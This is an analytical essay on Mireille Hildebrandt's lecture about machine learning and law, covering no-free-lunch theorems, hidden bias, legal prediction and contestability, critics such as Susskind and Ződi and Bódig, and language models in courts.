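The lecture's first example of what machine learning can do comes from a *Guardian* report of May 2015, in which Geoffrey Hinton, then a researcher at Google, described "thought vectors". The software gives every word a vector, a list of numbers that fixes the word's position in an imaginary space of meanings. In Hinton's example, if you take the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France and add the one for Italy, you get Rome.

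In a toy version with two numbers per word, France might be (2, 1), Paris (2, 4) and Italy (7, 1). Subtracting France from Paris leaves (0, 3), which represents the step from a country to its capital. Adding that step to Italy gives (7, 4), and the program looks for the nearest word, which should be Rome. Real systems use far more numbers and learn them from which words appear near each other in large collections of text. For translation, software encodes a whole English sentence in this way and decodes the result into French.

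In 1948, Shannon showed how much of the surface of a language statistics alone could reproduce. He opened a book at random, found a given word, copied the word after it, and then repeated the process with the copied word. The resulting string included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", though nobody had meant anything by it. This experiment links Shannon to machine translation more directly than his definition of entropy does, but Hildebrandt doesn't mention it.

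She objects to calling such a vector a thought, and she doubts that two sentences in different languages can express the same thought. The idea reminds her of Leibniz's hope for a universal language, an apt comparison because Wiener chose Leibniz as the patron saint of cybernetics. Her legal example is the English trust, in which one person holds property for the benefit of another. Lawyers can compare it with a foundation in a continental system, but they generally agree that the trust, with its particular legal effects, doesn't exist there. A program that mapped "trust" onto the nearest continental term might help a student find the right chapter of a textbook, but it could badly mislead a client about who owns a house.

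Hildebrandt suggests that turning everything into bits may itself impose a universal language. That claim is too broad, because a scanned Dutch judgment consists entirely of bits but is still in Dutch and still uses Dutch legal concepts. The risk arises when software treats nearby points as interchangeable, and a human translator who writes "trust" for "foundation" makes the same mistake.

### No free lunch, and hidden bias

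Her other example is the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert developed, in part with William Macready. She takes them to show that nobody can tell whether a learning program's conclusions are correct without relying on some prior assumption, or bias. The program's performance depends on how closely its assumptions match cases outside its training data. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because no dataset includes future cases.

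The result is true because it averages over all possible problems and counts each equally, a condition the lecture leaves out. Suppose a program has seen a court decide three similar cases, all for the tenant, and must predict the next two. Those could go tenant–tenant, tenant–landlord, landlord–tenant or landlord–landlord. A program that predicts the tenant both times gets two, one, one and none right, an average of one out of two. A program that predicts the landlord both times gets none, one, one and two right, also an average of one. If all four outcomes count equally, no way of learning from past cases is better than tossing a coin.

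Courts don't behave like that, because they follow precedent. After three wins for tenants, a fourth is usually more likely than not, so the first program will generally beat the second, and more data will usually help it. The theorem is consistent with some learning methods working better than others in practice, and with reliable predictions about courts. It shows that any advantage comes from an assumption about the world, in this case that the court will go on as before. That assumption fails if the legislature rewrites tenancy law, however many old cases the program has learned from. Wiener had run into a practical version of this during the war. His best predictors for smooth curves overreacted to small irregularities, so the right design depended on the kind of curve being predicted.

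Hildebrandt argues that bias makes learning possible, and that the problem is "not in the bias, but in hidden bias". She compares bias with the rules of thumb people use to find their way around, and with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that every reader starts from prejudgments. People avoid serious error by testing their assumptions against the world. The danger comes when they mistake an assumption for a mirror of reality, or can't test it because they don't know it is there.

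Hildebrandt's argument depends on a broad use of the word "bias". For Wolpert, a bias is any assumption that leads a program to prefer one generalisation to another, such as the assumption that similar cases will have similar outcomes. To most lawyers, it means unfair treatment. Wolpert's theorem shows that bias in his sense is unavoidable, but it implies nothing about unfair treatment. Disclosing an unfair bias doesn't always fix it, either. A lender that openly charged disabled customers more would have no hidden bias, but its policy would still be wrong. Secrecy makes unfairness harder to find and challenge, which is reason enough to object to it, but a biased system can be wrong in other ways too.

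### Which legal conclusions need the mathematics?

Shannon was wary of borrowings like these. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's 1956 verdict that information theory "has certainly been sold, if not oversold", which followed a remark about its use in economics and other social sciences. Noll also quotes the engineer John Pierce, who warned that the nonsense people had written about the theory didn't discredit it.

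Hildebrandt has a partial defence, since she disclaims any mathematical theory of law and mainly wants lawyers to learn how engineers think. Her sketch of Shannon is useful for that, despite its slips. Her main legal demand, that people should be able to contest what automated systems decide about them, doesn't depend on Shannon. Someone refused a loan needs to know the grounds in order to challenge them, regardless of the decision's entropy. The case for keeping some ambiguity in law has to rest on what courts do with open wording, because Shannon's redundancy doesn't support it and Wiener's cybernetics counts against it.

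The no-free-lunch result adds more to the argument than the rest of the mathematics, even in its limited form. Wolpert's theorem implies that every program that generalises from past cases to new ones has to favour some patterns over others. A company therefore can't defend its software by saying that it has no assumptions and simply follows the data. A judge or a rejected applicant can always sensibly ask which patterns the software favours and why anyone should expect them to hold in the case at hand.

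## What did the lecture ask lawyers to do, and how was it received?

Questioning a program's assumptions only helps people who are in a position to do it, and Hildebrandt ends the lecture with what lawyers could do about that. She doesn't want them to reject prediction. She cites the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Holmes told his readers to look at the law as a bad man would, caring only about the consequences for himself. He also thought the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". Machine learning can make the kind of predictions he had in mind.

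Following the Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr, Hildebrandt asks who should get the predictions. Holmes's bad man is subject to the law and wants to know the consequences before he acts. Tax and criminal justice authorities, she says, instead use machine learning to anticipate what citizens will do, and potentially to pre-empt it. Suppose a program estimates that a tribunal would allow a certain tax deduction 70% of the time. A taxpayer who sees the estimate can use it to decide whether to claim the deduction or appeal a refusal. If only the tax office sees it, along with an estimate of who is likely to appeal, the office can refuse the deduction to people who will probably give up, even though the forecast about the tribunal is just as accurate.

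Hildebrandt concludes that the engineers who build such tools should primarily serve the people subject to the law, and that access shouldn't depend on being able to pay a corporate law firm. She doesn't say who would fund this. Her suspicion of official prediction is also not always warranted. When a tax office uses a program to choose which returns to audit, it predicts something about the taxpayer, but the taxpayer can still explain the return and go to court over it.

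### Pre-emption and the loss of reasons

Near the end, Hildebrandt returns to Arendt's fear that behaviourism could come true and adds the passage that leads up to it. Arendt describes a society of jobholders that demands only "a sheer automatic functioning" from its members, who have little left to decide except to give up their individuality. Hildebrandt calls this description "depressingly accurate". She thinks data-driven agents could take this further, because they can predict what people will do without any account of why.

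That inference from prediction to the loss of reasons is too quick. If you know an honest friend's reasons, you can predict that she will repay a loan, and a lawyer can often predict a careful judge's decision by reading the statute the judge will apply. Holmes's prophecies would be hopeless if judges didn't respond to reasons in fairly regular ways.

The trouble starts when somebody acts on the prediction before the person has done anything. Suppose software predicts that a football supporter will start a fight at an away match, and the police stop him from boarding the train. He has no act to explain and can't prove that he would have behaved, and the police never find out whether the prediction was right. If they had arrested him after a fight, a court would have had to ask what he did, whether he meant to do it and whether he was defending himself. It can't ask those questions when he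 hasn't acted. On this reading, Hildebrandt's warning holds even if people never turn into automatons, and she offers little evidence that they will.

Courts have ways of dealing with prediction. When a judge refuses bail because the accused may flee, the accused hears the grounds and can argue against them. People who never learn that a system has acted on a prediction about them can't use that safeguard.

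### The disagreement with Richard Susskind

Richard Susskind, a British writer on the future of the legal profession, expected a new occupation, "legal knowledge engineers", who would standardise the law and package it in systems for lawyers, paralegals and the public. He welcomed the prospect of non-lawyers financing and managing legal services under ordinary market conditions.

Hildebrandt concedes much of this. She agrees that lawyers have no self-evident right to profit from the law, and she expects that they will soon have to show what they add in a market that evaluates their work in machine-readable terms. But she objects to treating law as a tool like any other, to be compared with its rivals on speed, efficiency and effectiveness. She follows the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that law has to serve justice, legal certainty and policy goals even though these often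 conflict. A service that settled every dispute over a rental deposit by offering the average award would be quick and cheap, but it would shortchange the tenant with an unusual case, and no court would get to decide whether the average award was right.

For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, though, the realistic alternative may be no award at all. Susskind has an answer to that problem and Hildebrandt doesn't, although she also worries about access. They are also partly discussing different things. According to *Research Study on Computational Law*, from COHUBICOL, a later project led by Hildebrandt, Susskind thinks the market moves legal services from bespoke work towards commodities. This can happen to wills without happening to judgments. Hildebrandt's fear applies once the packaged service also settles what the law means, because no competing supplier can correct that.

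### How far would the demands secure contestability?

Hildebrandt spends only a few lines on what she wants lawyers to do. She asks them to work with computer scientists on redesigning data-driven systems. She wants to "build contestation into the heart" of these systems by requiring alternative learning algorithms and open source code, so that people can contest and reset the defaults. For example, if a bank's program refused a loan to a self-employed translator with an irregular income, the translator could contest the defaults behind the refusal.

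Open source code would let the translator's adviser read the program's instructions, but in machine learning these mostly describe how to learn. Whatever counted against the translator is in the numbers the program derived from past loans. Two banks could run identical code and treat her differently because their records differ. She would need access to the trained model and probably to some of the data, which includes other customers' financial details.

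She would learn more from an alternative algorithm. If another program with different assumptions approved the loan, she would have evidence that the refusal depended on a choice the bank had made. This is a sensible response to hidden bias, but it works less well when both programs are trained on the same records, since they may reproduce the same old prejudice and reach the same result. When their results differ, somebody still has to decide which one to follow.

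Resetting a default works for a search engine, where a user can turn off personalised results. The translator can't reset the bank's lending threshold, and few people would want her to. She needs someone with the authority to overturn the refusal and a duty to consider her arguments. Hildebrandt insists on "effective legal remedies" earlier in the lecture, but at the end she lists only technical measures and doesn't say who would hear the complaint.

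The bank's own lawyers can also collaborate with its engineers. Hildebrandt later recognized part of this problem when she asked, in *Introductory Address* (2023), a conference position paper, whether developers of legal technology should sign a charter like the one that binds practising lawyers.

The British Post Office scandal, mentioned in Radboud University's interview with Hildebrandt, *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, is still a good reason to keep the technical demands. Courts wrongly convicted subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on figures from faulty accounting software. The defendants had independent courts and a formal right to contest the charges, but they lacked the means to show that the software was wrong. The software wasn't a learning system, so the problem is wider than the one Hildebrandt describes.

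### Did most lawyers come to depend on machine learning?

In 2015 Hildebrandt predicted that within ten years most lawyers would depend on machine learning for an overview of relevant legislation, case law "and even legal arguments". Her prediction was bolder than that of Harry Surden, an American law professor. As she read him, he expected machine learning only to approximate human skills for the foreseeable future, though it might take over some routine tasks.

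The part about case law was already partly true. COHUBICOL, the project mentioned above, reports that the legal research service Westlaw had been using machine learning to retrieve cases for more than a decade, so its users relied on machine learning whether or not they knew it. But the project also quotes Surden's 2021 judgment that the use of machine learning in law was "not extremely widespread", and it found it hard to get a clear picture. Both can be true if Surden meant tools that lawyers choose for their predictions or analysis, not the ranking inside an ordinary search.

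Chatbots then made the choice much easier. By the time of the Radboud interview, a Dutch judge had used ChatGPT to help determine damages in a lawsuit. The Dutch judiciary has since become stricter. According to Hogeschool Leiden's *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak* (2026), the judiciary's governing council forbids judges and clerks to use commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In December 2025 the judiciary released its own assistant, RechtspraakGPT, for summarising, structuring and rewriting text outside the core work of deciding cases. So in at least one country, official policy still kept judges from depending on such tools for legal arguments after the ten years were up.

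The forecast of dependence was probably right about search but remains unproven about arguments. Lawyers would be dependent if they couldn't manage when the tool failed, or could no longer tell when its answer was wrong. Counting those who have tried a chatbot wouldn't show this, since someone can use a tool every day and still manage without it.

### Reviewers and critics

Hildebrandt takes up that last possibility in *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2017), which she calls a twin of the lecture. She compares two waves of artificial intelligence in law. The older one, jurimetrics, treated legal argument as pure logic. Holmes had objected that the life of the law was experience, and machine learning does use a kind of experience, drawn from data. She therefore thinks it may be far more successful at predicting the content of the law. But the word "experience"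 is a little misleading here, because, as she had already warned in the lecture, human legal experience comes from people who are fragile and self-conscious.

Daithí Mac Síthigh reviewed this paper, not the lecture, for Jotwell in October 2017. He singled out the catch-22 in which lawyers lose the skills they would need to verify a machine's output. He also welcomed Hildebrandt's scepticism about who funds legal technology, and said that law schools might need to change if their graduates were to question such systems. The review is sympathetic, but Jotwell's subtitle is "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", so a favourable review there shows a colleague's interest in the paper without showing that it withstood close scrutiny.

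Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law*, discuss Hildebrandt with two other legal theorists, Roger Brownsword and William Lucy. They quote her contrast between "information and behaviour" and "meaning and action", and note her influence on Lucy, who had announced the death of law. One of Brownsword's examples is a golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on a fixed path. A club that used to punish members for driving across the grass no longer needs a rule against it, because the cart can't go there.

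Ződi and Bódig reply that this is less new than it looks. Hildebrandt's picture of law fits contract or criminal law, where people decide for themselves how to comply and argue about it afterwards. But modern states also produce masses of technical regulation, such as requirements to fit a fire alarm of a certain specification. These rules leave people much less choice than a duty not to injure others carelessly, and regulators can often turn them into checklists and then into software.

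This is a fair correction to the lecture, which says little about regulation of this kind, but it doesn't remove the difference. A builder who thinks the fire alarm rule doesn't cover a garden shed can leave the alarm out and defend that reading in court. If the electricity won't switch on without an approved alarm, the builder can't act on that reading. Ződi and Bódig themselves hold that a rule guides people normatively only while they can practicably disobey it.

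They also point out that people own and design these systems. The golf cart's driver no longer has a rule to follow, but the law can still direct the people who choose the cart's settings. This helps Hildebrandt's cause because it identifies someone to sue. Lucy had suggested that human control might fade once machines learn from data, which Ződi and Bódig dismiss as hypothetical. But they set aside predictive systems in legal decision-making and concentrate on code that blocks conduct, whereas the lecture is mainly about learning systems. A program may learn to reject certain job applicants by a pattern that, unlike the cart's path, nobody chose, though somebody did choose to use the program.

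Their remaining complaint is that Hildebrandt and Brownsword discuss the social causes of change only occasionally, which makes technology seem to drive everything. They argue that voters keep demanding regulation but governments struggle to pay the staff to carry it out, so software that promises savings is hard to refuse. An example from Hildebrandt's Radboud interview supports them. The European Court of Human Rights once had a backlog of 16,000 cases, and people proposed predicting outcomes because there wasn't enough money or enough good lawyers to clear it. If shortages like this are the cause, making the program more contestable wouldn't address them, and hiring more lawyers might do more for the Rule of Law.

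### From the lecture to COHUBICOL

Hildebrandt got the chance to try the collaboration she had called for through COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law"), a project funded by the European Research Council. It brought together lawyers and computer scientists from 2019 to 2023 and formally ended on 1 January 2024. The team built an online "Typology of legal technologies", which compares what vendors claim for their products with what anyone can substantiate. The project had also promised paired vocabularies of legal and computing terms, according to COHUBICOL's *Innovation of Legal Method*. Hildebrandt also co-founded a journal that publishes each article with a reply from a scholar in the other discipline.

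The project also ran into the obstacles that open source code was supposed to remove. Hildebrandt told Radboud University that vendors often use trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny, that their terms of service often leave the risk with the buyer, and that law firms and public bodies buy anyway for fear of missing out. Her advice became more modest. The abstract of her 2024 Dutch article, in LSTS's *Article published in Dutch journal Rechtstreeks by Prof Mireille Hilderbrandt*, says lawyers don't need to become software developers but should learn to ask the right questions when they acquire these tools. That is easier than redesigning the architecture of the onlife world, but it depends on buyers being willing to refuse a purchase.

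The most useful new idea is a distinction in *Introductory Address* between systems whose output itself has legal effect and systems that influence legal decisions made by people. Hildebrandt keeps the term "computational law" for the first kind, such as a contract clause that makes the contract's validity depend on a predicted judgment. She thinks this has no future in constitutional democracies. She is more worried about the second kind, which has an "effect on legal effect" while people formally remain in charge. For example, a court might use predictions to decide which applications to hear first. A judge still decides every case, but people whose cases the software ranks low wait longer, and there is no ruling on the delay that they can appeal.

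She also argues that the gap between a rule and its execution protects people, because it lets an independent judge interpret the rule, so she rejects the idea that the Rule of Law means closing that gap. Her argument seems right for a rule about reasonable care, but less so for a benefit that depends only on the number and ages of someone's children. For that benefit, a program that showed its calculations might be easier to challenge than a clerk who didn't. Hildebrandt allows for such cases by asking whether some legal norms are algorithmic in themselves.

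### Do language models weaken the contrast between meaning and information?

Hildebrandt had partly allowed for systems that write fluent legal prose, though they might seem to refute the lecture. In 2015 she wrote that deep learning did a "pretty good job" of simulating language and so of generating meaning, which readers supply. Her slides for a 2023 talk, *Abduction in LLMs*, apply this to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. She argues that a model, like writing by itself, performs no speech acts, and that it learns from traces of "language behaviours". Lawyers may use a model's output as information about the law or as a means of persuasion, and an authority may treat it as a decision.

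*The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Legal Speech* similarly argues that judgments and statutes get their force from institutional authority, which AI systems lack. Better AI writing wouldn't weaken this argument, but the argument doesn't show that models fail to grasp meaning. A law professor can understand a case and still write a draft judgment that has no legal effect.

Whether models have access to meaning is a separate dispute. Catanzaro, in *The Dead Law Theory*, calls computational interpretation of the law a category error, because predicting the next piece of text only manipulates symbols, without access to their meaning. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which a model can capture, though they don't credit models with minds. Some evidence supports their view. The University of Reading's *Can language models like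 ChatGPT use words meaningfully* describes research showing that models store grammatical categories that nobody explicitly marked in the training data.

If Durt and colleagues are right, Hildebrandt's contrast is too sharp. A dispute over whether "vehicle" in an insurance contract includes an electric scooter is partly about how people use the word, and usage statistics are evidence of that. But this doesn't mean a judge should let a model answer the question. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reject proposals of this kind and argue that language models are "not yet fit" for use in judges' chambers. Better models could overcome that objection, but they wouldn't affect Catanzaro's.

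Hildebrandt's main objection in the Radboud interview is that AI systems learn from the past and could fossilise the law. RechtspraakGPT is an example of this lag. Hogeschool Leiden says its training data ends eighteen months before its release and that it has no access to the web. But a model can work with a new judgment if someone gives it the text, and human lawyers also learn only from past cases. The risk of fossilisation comes more from courts and litigants deferring to forecasts. If parties settle whenever a program gives them poor odds, fewer of the cases that might have changed the law will reach a judge.

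The fluency of language models does change Hildebrandt's argument about reasons. In 2015 she feared that systems would act on people without asking for reasons or giving any. A bank can now have a language model write the translator a courteous letter explaining why it refused her loan, even if the letter has no connection with the program that scored her. Hildebrandt's 2023 slides describe a similar gap between a judge's actual and stated reasons. A judge may be inclined to convict because of a bad breakfast, yet still has to give a valid legal reason, and this requirement limits what the judge can decide. By that standard, the letter is useful only if the bank has to reconsider once the translator proves the stated ground false, and can't simply generate another letter.
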